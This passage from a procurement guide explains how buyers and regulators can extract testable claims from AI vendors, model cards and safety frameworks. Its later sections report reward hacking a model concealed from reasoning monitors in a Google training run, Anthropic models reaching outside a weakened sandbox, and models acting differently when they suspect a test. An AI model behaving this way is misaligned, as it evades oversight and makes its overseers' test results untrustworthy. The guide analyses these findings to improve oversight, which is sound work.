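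To pick the five, the buyer can write next to each question which answer would change its decision, and how. The hospital from the earlier examples might do it like this:

| Question | Answer that matters | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|---|
| Do you or your suppliers train on our patients' data? | Yes, and we can't switch it off | Refuse |
| Have you tested dosing advice for children? | Not measured | Keep it out of the children's ward |
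| How much notice do you give before changing the model? | None | Add a notice period to the contract |
| In which region did you train the model? | None | Drop the question |

The ACLU asks a version of the last question because it cares about AI's environmental effects and a bad answer might change its decision. A hospital that would buy the product regardless of the answer wastes one of its five questions by asking it.

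The hospital should then test the finalists on its own cases. It could take 300 real dosing questions, remove the patients' details, and have its pharmacists write down the correct answers before testing any product. The vendors shouldn't see the questions in advance, and the hospital should record which version it tested. A product that gives dangerous advice 1% of the time would still get through 300 questions without giving any about 5% of the time. So a test with no dangerous answers is good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

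The test can also expose a false claim. Suppose a vendor says its assistant gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, and the hospital finds three cases in 300. If the vendor's figure were right for the hospital's questions, a sample of 300 would contain three or more cases only about 0.4% of the time. The vendor may not have lied, because its own test questions might have been easier, but the hospital has still learned that the figure doesn't apply to its patients.

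Whoever scores the results shouldn't know which product is which, because scorers are tempted to give a famous vendor the benefit of the doubt when its answer has a gap. A colleague outside the panel can easily replace vendor names with letters in both the results and the written answers, although a distinctive product may still be recognisable. Two people can agree what a 3 would look like on the three-point scale, then score each answer separately. They should finish the blind scoring before looking at anything that depends on who the vendor is, such as its finances and references.

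For riskier products, the buyer may want more than its own test. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a purchasing guide, recommends that contracts for "substantial-risk" systems require independent validation of performance claims, set success criteria for any pilot, and give independent experts the right to audit.

### Making the answers binding

Many standard contracts define the signed document as the whole agreement, so a vendor's answers, however specific, may count for little unless the buyer attaches them to the contract. The coalition seems to have understood this from the start. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment article, co-written by a San José employee, describes two of the coalition's templates, the FactSheet and a set of standard contract clauses, as critical to reforming AI procurement.

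A *warranty* is a contractual promise that something is true, with consequences if it isn't. The hospital could attach the vendor's answers as a schedule and add something like this, which its lawyers would need to adapt:

> The answers in Schedule 1 are true and complete on the date of signature. The vendor will correct an answer within seven days of learning that it is no longer true. The hospital may inspect the records behind any answer once a year, and after any serious incident. If an answer was materially false, or the vendor fails to correct it in time, the hospital may suspend the product, stop paying for it, and end the contract without a fee.

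The first sentence turns an answer with no consequences for the vendor into one that could cost it money. The second matters because vendors update AI products so often that a true answer in January may be false by March. Without the third, the hospital might never find out. The last gives the hospital a remedy that doesn't require going to court, which is important because few hospitals will sue over a questionnaire.

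An honest vendor risks little by warranting a past test result, such as "We tested version 4.1 on 400 dosing questions and found three dangerous answers." Promising that "dangerous answers will stay below 1%" is riskier because the rate depends partly on how the hospital uses the product, so a careful vendor will refuse or charge for the risk. The hospital can settle for a warranty of the past result and the right to end the contract if its own repeat test comes out much worse.

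Warranties will also make some vendors more cautious, and after a lawyer's review a vendor may replace a confident paragraph about testing with "not measured". The hospital loses nothing, since it had little reason to rely on a claim the vendor wouldn't stand behind. A more serious problem is that a small vendor may be unable to pay damages if it breaks a warranty, so with such a vendor the right to stop paying is worth more than the right to claim damages.

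### What public purchasing rules require

US federal agencies have to ask for some of this when they buy a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, they must request at least four things:

1. the acceptable use policy;
2. a model card, system card or data card;
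3. guidance for users, such as tutorials;
4. a way for users to report bad outputs.

A careless vendor could supply all four, since a general inbox is enough for the last. An agency that wants more can ask for the results and methods of bias tests, the instructions built into the model, and any filters a reseller has added. These requests should focus on the memorandum's two principles, that models be truthful and ideologically neutral. An agency worried about dangerous capabilities or security incidents would need another basis for asking about them.

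The memorandum is stronger on consequences. OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It also suggests agencies consider asking for updated disclosures when vendors add new AI features. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large federal purchasing schemes, went further with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes its outputs less truthful or more biased, or degrades its performance. The government may run its own automated tests, including tests for safety and truthfulness, and may suspend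 use of the model at any time. The law firm Wiley adds, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), that contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

GSA's clause requires the contractor to report material changes and gives the government a way to check. Its main weakness is that the contractor decides first whether a change is "material". A buyer that borrows the clause could add a numerical threshold, such as any drop of more than two points on the buyer's own test. The clause also requires only "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate, and a breach of that duty is much harder to prove than a failure to deliver a promised result. GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its ordinary regulations and plans a formal rulemaking that could change it.

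European public buyers can use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version covers many of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. The clauses are voluntary, so they bind a vendor only if the buyer puts them in the contract. They are also templates, so the buyer still has to decide what level of accuracy it needs.

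### When the vendor didn't build the model

Many vendors that filled in a FactSheet had built their product on someone else's model. They told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't answer some questions because the model's developer had never given them the information. One vendor suggested adding a tick-box for common models, since "everyone is using GPT". OMB warns agencies that what a reseller can tell them depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. The GovAI Coalition now has a separate FactSheet for service providers.

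A buyer should first ask which model and version the product uses and who runs it. The buyer can then sort the other questions by who can answer them.

| Question | Who should know |
|---|---|
| What instructions, filters and reference documents did you add to the model? | Vendor |
| How often does the finished product give dangerous dosing advice? | Vendor |
| Which of the developer's safeguards are switched on in your account? | Vendor, with confirmation from the developer |
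| How long does the developer keep our prompts, and who there can read them? | Developer |
| What did the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities find? | Developer |
| When will the developer withdraw this version? | Developer |

Vendors shouldn't be able to answer the second question with the developer's system card. The developer tested its own model, perhaps with different instructions and filters, and probably never tried the vendor's dosing tool. The third question matters because a developer may offer different safeguards to different customers, as OpenAI does for those with trusted access.

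For questions that only the developer can answer, "our supplier has not told us" should be the start of another request. The hospital could write:

> Please send this question to your model supplier by 10 January. Forward its written reply to us unedited, with the name of the person who answered. If it refuses or has not replied by 31 January, send us a copy of your request and any response.

The vendor is the developer's customer, so it may get an answer where the hospital wouldn't. If it doesn't, the hospital at least has proof that the vendor asked. The hospital can then look for the answer in the developer's public documents, or treat the gap as a risk to manage itself. The contract should also require the vendor to pass on any notice from the developer about changes, incidents or withdrawal within a set number of days.

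The federal government uses "flowdown", which requires the main contractor to put certain duties into its own contracts with suppliers. Under GSA's clause, the contractor uses statements from its subcontractors and records of how it vetted them to prove compliance. Wiley explains that a subcontractor here is a supplier that handles government data. A developer that runs the model on its own servers and receives the agency's prompts would presumably qualify, but one that only published the model's weights would not, as long as the contractor runs the model itself.

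Some companies wanted that line. An Nvidia executive told GSA that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the contractors' association PSC (2026) called the flowdown duties in an earlier draft unworkable for developers of open-weight models. They have a point, because such a developer may not know that the vendor exists. But the buyer can then be left with nobody upstream who has to answer its questions. The buyer should ask the vendor to run the missing tests, which it can do because open weights give it the whole model.

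### Buying without much bargaining power

A town of 20,000 people can't make a large vendor rewrite its contract, but it can use answers that larger buyers have obtained, starting with the coalition's registry. When a FactSheet there says that results are available on request, the town can request them, and the vendor would find it awkward to refuse. Kuehnert and colleagues also suggest that governments share their experiences as customers. Calling another town that has used the product for a year may be more informative than reading the FactSheet, especially if the caller asks what went wrong and how long the vendor took to fix it.

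Small buyers should ask for things the vendor can easily provide. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), the commentator Law Zava recommends borrowing the structure of GSA's clause for private contracts without assuming that the buyer has GSA's bargaining power. Zava's priority is a promise the buyer can test. The buyer gets access to the replacement model and runs its own tests, rather than only learning when the old model will be withdrawn. A vendor that already offers both versions to larger customers might agree to give a small buyer two weeks with them.

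If the vendor won't negotiate, the town can email its questions and say in the same email that it will rely on the answers when deciding whether to buy. This is weaker than a warranty, but it leaves a dated record, and in many places a seller that lies to win a sale takes a legal risk even without a special clause. The town can also choose a monthly subscription over a three-year deal. It will pay more per month but keep the ability to leave, which is its main leverage.

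The town can also test the product itself, using fifty questions from its own files that a clerk could prepare in a day or two. If the product gets all 50 right, the town has reasonable evidence that it fails less than about 6% of the time on questions like those. That might be good enough for a chatbot that tells residents when to put out their bins, but it would be far too weak for one that tells them whether they qualify for housing aid. For a product like that, the town should wait until a larger buyer has tested it, or leave the AI features switched off. The town should therefore first ask whether administrators can disable the AI without losing the product's main functions, a question included in GovRAMP's guide.

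## Getting falsifiable claims out of model cards and system cards

A town with no bargaining power can still read what the developer of the underlying model has published about it. Larger buyers should start there too, because asking about something already published wastes a question. But model cards and system cards usually mix falsifiable claims with unfalsifiable ones, sometimes in the same sentence.

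Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists the ways Google cleaned the model's training data. One is deduplication, which someone with access to the data could check by looking for duplicates. Another is safety filtering "in-line with Google's commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly". No observation could contradict that, because Google doesn't say what the commitment requires it to filter out. Google reused some of this card's wording when the Transparency Index asked how it acquires its data, and the scorers gave that answer a score of 0, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

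### Taking one claim at a time

A reader can pick a single claim and ask what the developer tested, on which version, with what elicitation, against what threshold, and what it decided as a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is good practice because one paragraph of its summary, on chemical and biological weapons, contains the answers to most of these questions. That paragraph uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

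| Question | Answer in the summary | What to look for in the full card |
|---|---|---|
| What did Anthropic test? | Ability to help with known and novel weapons | The name of each test and a sample question |
| On which version? | Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than the public Fable 5.1 | Whether the tested copy was the final one |
| With what elicitation? | None given | Tools, number of attempts, and what the testers did about refusals |
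| Against what threshold? | CB-1, which the model met, and CB-2, which it did not | The test result that would have meant CB-2 |
| What did it decide? | To give Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 | What it would have done if the model had reached CB-2 |

Readers often focus too much on whether a model crosses the threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic again concluded that its new model, Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence, from an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However,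 no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

These are useful numbers, and an outsider with the submissions could grade them again. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't reached CB-2, but he complains that he can't tell what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind. Would 30 working days have been enough, or a feasibility score of 5? If Anthropic doesn't say, the results can go up with every new model while the conclusion stays the same, and no reader can ever show that the conclusion was wrong. A buyer or regulator could ask for the missing number in one sentence:

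> Which results on this exercise would have led you to conclude that the model had reached CB-2, and when did you write them down?

### What the cards of open-weight models contain

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found model cards for 498 and fields specifically about safety for 376.

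The safety sections are much weaker than those counts suggest. Many rely on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, and omit the testing methods, the failures observed, and the kinds of attack that make the model less safe. That warning sounds like an admission but is only reassurance, because it is true of practically every language model.

Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for safety terms and found terms about information security in 288 cards, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and harmful bias in 183. These counts probably overstate how many cards contain evidence, because a developer can mention biological weapons without having tested for them.

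The number of terms depended mainly on which developer wrote the card. Meta and Google used many, while Alibaba used few in its Qwen cards. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation, so a high download count doesn't indicate that the model's risks have been documented. One of the developer's older cards is probably a better guide for a buyer to what its next card will contain.

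Developers often train a model partly on the output of other models, and few disclose this in any standard way. Without that disclosure, a buyer can't tell whether the model refuses dangerous requests because of its own developer's work or because it imitates another developer's model. A good question to add to a questionnaire is "Which other models' outputs did you train on, and for which stage of training?", because a training log could show that an answer is false.

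In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) found a similar pattern by reading ten cards closely. They checked the cards against 43 ethical requirements they had drawn up, mostly from published guidelines. All ten cards explained the data, the training process or the results, and six assessed the risks of using the model. Very few explained what the developer had done about security, safety or privacy, so the reader usually learns that there is a risk but not whether anyone reduced it. Ten cards is a small sample, but five came from cards that earlier studies had praised, so a random sample might well look worse.

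Chae and colleagues cite several works, including a 2024 survey by Liang and others, showing that developers often neglect the sections on bias, risks and limitations. These sections are optional in the standard templates. Mitchell and colleagues wanted error rates for each group of people, but the templates accept any text, so a developer can write "may produce biased output" instead.

### What system cards leave out

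The large laboratories write far longer documents, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) now provides a checklist for judging one part of them, the reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society on what a reader needs to know about such a benchmark, and the resulting standard has 28 items. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some apply only if people grade the answers and others only if a model does.

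Many of the items are the clauses that a good questionnaire would contain anyway, such as the exact version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of questions, and how human experts scored. A few are less obvious:

- which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability;
- what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance;
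- how long staff had to interpret the results before release;
- any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

An asker should borrow the last two. "Two days" is a short answer that a rushed developer would hate to give. If a developer falsely reported no disagreement, a former employee could contradict it.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend replacing details that could help an attacker with a statement from an independent body that has seen them. They also stress that STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every item while running an easy test on a dangerous model.

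Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the list to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately, then all three settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. On their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable items and Google DeepMind's at least partly met 5 of 19. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

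Of the 23 items, 16 were at least partly met by at least one company, and eight of those were fully met. When a developer leaves out one of these 16, it can't easily claim that the information is too dangerous or too valuable to publish, because it or a competitor has already published the equivalent. For a virology test, for example, only Google DeepMind gave margins of error, and only the other two companies gave the human experts' scores. A buyer could send each company the page where a competitor published what it left out.

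No company met the remaining seven items, which included a sample question, full elicitation details, and the conditions that would have falsified the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish examples of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk. They don't ask for a binding rule, since a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. This seems like a reasonable compromise, and it would have answered Mowshowitz's complaint.

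All three researchers also helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard, and the reports they graded were published before it existed. They examined only one report per company and thought reporting was improving, so the exact scores are out of date, but the omissions are still worth checking for in a new card.

### How a true number can mislead

Reed and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI reported a correct figure that would have led many readers to conclude, wrongly, that o3 was no better at virology than the older model o1. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one right choice per question, and both models scored 59%.

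SecureBio later tested both models with the format it recommends, in which a model has to pick out every correct choice. On this much harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have had a ceiling that kept a better model from scoring higher. This wasn't concealment, because OpenAI had disclosed its format and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But a regulator who relied on "no improvement" would have missed a real improvement. Whenever a new model scores the same as an old one, a regulator can ask whether the test could have shown a difference.

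Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. The new model looked somewhat better than its predecessors on every test. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test, which makes the model look better by comparison. The same score can mean "slightly better than our last model" and "at least as good as an expert", and these descriptions call for very different precautions.

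### Results with the safeguards on and off

A developer can also make a model look less dangerous by testing it only with its safeguards on. McCaslin and colleagues, citing work by Bowen and others, warn that such results would understate the danger if someone later found a jailbreak. If the developer tests only with the safeguards off, a customer learns little about the product it will use. The 2.1% refusal rate in SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra was easy to misread for this reason. A card should give both results on the same questions.

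Anthropic is unusually well placed to do this. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sells one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a programming blog, points out that Anthropic put both configurations of version 5.1 in one table of results. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line, because its cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A sales department would rather not print that. It's a measurement of usefulness rather than danger, but the same two columns would work for harmful requests.

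paddo also found something in the card that a buyer could easily miss. Fable's safeguards can hand a request to a second, fallback model, and in Anthropic's own attack tests every successful attack ran on that fallback. So a customer who buys "Fable 5.1" is really buying two models, and the weaker results may belong to the one that isn't in the product's name.

> For each dangerous-capability test, give the result with all safeguards off and the result for the product as we would receive it. If a safeguard passes some requests to another model, name that model, give its results on the same test, and say what share of requests it handles.

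### Late cards and missing cards

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break several promises, including the G7 code behind the Hiroshima reports and a pledge Google made in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limits. Google replied that the model had been tested before release and that documentation was forthcoming. That reply described a process and an intention but gave no test results.

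The card that followed was short, and an AI governance expert quoted in Fortune called it "meager". Critics said much the same about Meta's card for Llama 4. The report that Reed and colleagues scored is dated 27 June, months after the model came out. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was also late. It is dated 20 August, when customers were already using the model.

When a card is published after the model's release, the first customers have to decide without it and nobody outside the company can use it to object beforehand, though it can still help later buyers. It also makes it hard to tell whether the developer finished its tests before release, so a reader should look for test dates as well as the publication date.

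OpenAI published no safety report at all for GPT-4.1. Its reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. Yet OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. When the developer decides which models count as frontier models, an exemption like this is nearly impossible to dispute. A regulator or a large customer could make it visible:

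> List every model you have released in the past twelve months without a system card. For each, quote the rule that exempted it, and name any model it outperforms that does have a card.

Model cards now come out more promptly, at least from the companies that publish the most. Anthropic dated its card for version 5.1 the day it released the model, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6.2. Google's 2025 card was meager, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than ninety pages, with separate headings for elicitation and for independent outside testing. The headings aren't evidence in themselves, but they make empty sections much easier to notice.

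Even a card published on time describes the product as it was on one day. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), proposes adding a running record of safety flaws that the developer has fixed. Each flaw would get its own identifier, as security flaws in ordinary software already do. A hospital could then ask whether its version includes a particular fix, and the vendor would have to answer yes or no. The proposal mainly covers fixed flaws, so the hospital should also ask how many known flaws remain unfixed.

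### Google's silent shortcuts

During training, a model can sometimes score well by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers often catch it by reading the reasoning the model writes before its answer, where it may mention the shortcut.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the safety report. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

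Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen mentions of hacking fall by more than half and might have announced a success. If the model had taken 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that number had grown in line with the signs, to 1,260, the shortcuts it didn't mention would have increased about fourfold, from 112 to about 459.

By the same arithmetic, the number of shortcuts that the model did mention would have fallen by only 10%, from 888 to about 801, while the hacking words fell by 61%. The two figures may well be compatible, since a model can use such words several times about one shortcut or without taking one at all. But a reader can't tell how Google decided that a shortcut was silent.

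Unlike most claims in cards, Google's is falsifiable, because someone with the records of the run could recount the shortcuts. Google also published a comparison with a similar run in which the grader had no access to the reasoning. In that run, the mentions stayed roughly constant. If they had fallen just as much, Google's explanation would have been wrong. The evidence isn't conclusive, since two runs could differ by chance.

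The figures are much weaker evidence about the product. Google took them from a small run that was "not part of any production model", so 36.4% is not the rate for Gemini 4 Argon. Google could count only the shortcuts that left signs in the solutions, so the true silent share was higher if the model also learned to hide those signs.

These questions would connect the experiment to the model on sale:

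> Could a grader see Gemini 4 Argon's own reasoning at any stage of its training? If so, for how much of it, and when did you notice? In the small run, how many shortcuts did you examine at the start and at the end, and how did you decide which were silent? What share of the released version's shortcuts on the same tasks are silent?

A card also can't include results from a test that doesn't exist yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because researchers had not yet built a benchmark for it. Buyers of an older model should ask which newer tests the developer has run on it.

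### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the 3.1%

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 would reach outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in, by weakening the sandbox and counting how often the model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that this happened in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

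This is a good claim by the standards of most cards. It specifies a behaviour, a version and a rate, so an evaluator with the same scenarios could rerun them and get a conflicting result, such as 15%. Readers can also use it to reject the idea that all of Anthropic's recent models behave alike in this test, because a gap between 39% and 3.1% is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test was very small.

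In the comparison with Opus 5.5, however, the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to show that the models differ. If Anthropic saw the behaviour in 31 of 1,000 scenarios, the true rate for scenarios of that kind is probably between 2% and 4%. If it saw the behaviour in 1 of 32, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 16%. Both ranges include 3.3%.

The harder problem is that the model may have known it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's figure looks much lower. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's automated audit scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness of being tested, up from 36% for Opus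 5.5.

The institute counted cases in which the model considered the possibility. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state, and gave a score of 6 or more only when that state was connected to a concrete choice. The 43% is therefore arguably the more worrying figure, because in those transcripts the belief seemed to affect what the model did.

If the model never reached outside the sandbox when it suspected a test, then every case counted in the 3.1% came from scenarios in which it suspected nothing, and its rate in those scenarios must have been higher than 3.1%.

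| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Its rate in the other scenarios, at worst |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 96% | 78% |

Neither the 43% nor the 96% comes from the sandbox test, and it is an extreme assumption that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. A model might instead break out more readily when it thinks it is in an exercise, because it expects no harm to result, and its rate in real work would then be below 3.1%. Still, the table shows that the headline figure alone can't rule out a very bad rate in real use.

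cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic measures this awareness but offers little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. Anthropic doesn't hide the problem. It has said that the model's suspicions make its behaviour in the real world harder to predict, and in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August it lists, as a limitation, that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Those are honest warnings, but a regulator needs the size of the effect. Anthropic could look for it by making the scenarios more realistic until the suspicion drops, and checking whether the 3.1% moves.

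> What are the counts behind the 3.1% and the 39%? In how many scenarios did Mythos 5.2 suspect a test, and what was its rate in those scenarios and in the others? Did you train Mythos 5.2 on scenarios like these after Mythos 5 did badly? When did you first measure the 39%, and was Mythos 5 already in use at that point? In the past month of real work inside the company, how often did Mythos 5.2 use credentials or files from outside its sandbox, and out of how many sessions?

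The last question is the best because a model doing real work has fewer cues that it might be in a test. Congressman Casar asked Anthropic a similar question in August and did not receive a count.

### Where cards turn into promotion, and how to treat an admission

Cards have been falsifiable mostly where a developer counts a specific behaviour in a specific version, as Anthropic did with the sandbox, or reports a comparison that could have gone against it, as Google did. They are least falsifiable on training data and general commitments. The overall verdict is often hard to refute too, even when the evidence for it is good, because the developer calls a risk "low" without saying what would count as "moderate".

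Developers can give exact figures when those figures help sell a product. In its post announcing version 5.2, Anthropic gives the price to the dollar, says the model generates text up to 30% faster, and reports that it formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The same post describes Fable's safeguards as "strong". The figures on the safeguards are in the system card, which far fewer customers will read. A reader can ask for safety figures roughly as exact as the announcement's figures on speed.

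Anthropic's risk reports make its reasoning at least easier to attack. The August report divides the argument into numbered claims and rates each one separately, with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". These aren't probabilities, but a critic can say which step fails. In Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), the company acknowledges in a heading that it lacks high confidence in its elicitation, which undermines the claim directly above that its models are weak at complex deception.

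Anthropic wrote that heading voluntarily, and few people outside Google would have known about the small training run if Google had not disclosed it. Developers can fairly argue that if every admission leads to a hostile headline or a lost sale, while a rival that publishes nothing suffers no harm, the next card will contain fewer admissions.

But developers can choose which admissions to make. Google's 36.4% comes from a run that never became a product, and Anthropic's 39% belongs to a model it has since replaced. Both disclosures are valuable, but they are the kind that hurt a company least. An equally frank disclosure about the current product deserves more credit, and an asker should be slow to praise a developer for candour until it has made one.

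The fairest policy is probably to judge a disclosed number as if the asker had found it, and a missing number more harshly. A vendor's honesty about a 39% failure rate is not a reason for a hospital to buy its dosing assistant. But if one vendor's card reports 12 dangerous answers out of 400, and another's contains only a warning that the product "may make mistakes", the hospital should assume the second product is no better than the first until its vendor supplies a count.

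## Turning safety frameworks into questions about what was done

Unlike a model card, which describes a product that exists, a safety framework mostly describes what a developer will do later if one of its models turns out to be dangerous, so it may contain very little that could be false when it is published. Once a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds, someone can ask whether the developer did what it promised.

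"Do you have a safety framework?" is a weak question to put to a large developer, because a careless one can publish a framework and never act on it. It is better to pick one promise from the framework and ask for the record of how the developer carried it out.

### How a promise is put together

A complete promise has six parts: a capability, a threshold, a test, a required response, a decision-maker and any exceptions. The vendor of the hospital's dosing assistant could fit all six into a few lines:

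> Before each release, we test the new version on 400 dosing questions written by outside pharmacists. If it gives more than four dangerous answers, we will not release it until it passes a fresh set. Our medical director decides, and the chief executive cannot overrule her. The only exception is an update that fixes a security flaw, which we will announce as such.

A test log with five dangerous answers, followed by an ordinary release the next morning, would show that the vendor broke this promise. If the vendor had instead written, "If testing indicates unacceptable risk, we will take appropriate measures," nobody could show that it broke the promise, because the vendor would decide afterwards which risks were unacceptable and which measures were appropriate.

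A promise is about as checkable as its vaguest part. "We will stop development" is definite, but if the developer alone judges whether the condition for stopping has been met, it may never have to stop.

The table lists one promise from each of four large developers. OpenAI's comes from version 2 of its framework, which the company still referred to when it assessed its model Astra in September 2026. Google DeepMind's and Meta's come from the February 2025 versions of their frameworks. Both companies have since updated their frameworks, so anyone quoting either promise should check the current wording first.

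| Developer and date of text | Condition | Promised response | Who decides | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests, outside review | Chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" | "Plausible", "substantially"; delays depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself | Halt development until OpenAI has specified the safeguards needed at this level | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | "Many"; OpenAI specifies the safeguards; it may relax them if a rival has none |
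| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | General release only after a review finds the safety argument adequate | A company body that the text doesn't name | "Adequate"; the company's own compliance may depend on that of others |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough | Stop development | Meta | "Uniquely" |

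None of the four promises specifies a test score. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for the company to say in advance exactly which evaluations will count.

The word "uniquely" in Meta's promise is easy to overlook. If a competitor has already released a model that could help with the same attack, Meta's model no longer enables it uniquely, and the duty to stop may never arise. The least careful company in the industry can therefore keep Meta's promise from applying, even though the promise doesn't mention competitors.

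OpenAI's competitor clause is more open. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* pointed out in 2025. To do so, OpenAI has to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. An outsider can check for the public acknowledgement, so a regulator could ask whether OpenAI has ever used the clause and expect a yes or a no.

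The other weakness in OpenAI's text is in the sections on safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when version 2 came out, argues that these generally don't state a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without a stated level, a filter that stops 60% of attacks counts as a safeguard just as one that stops 99.9% does.

The promise in the table has already come due. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest level, called Critical. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. That leaves a period of 25 days to ask about:

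> On what date did you finish specifying the safeguards that a Critical model needs? Which training runs of Astra, or of models built from it, took place between 7 August and that date? If you did not halt development, which sentence of your framework allowed you to continue?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes the company's work on security, monitoring and alignment. But "pacing" could mean a full stop or a slightly slower schedule, and readers need dates to know which it was.

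### What happened to the promises to pause

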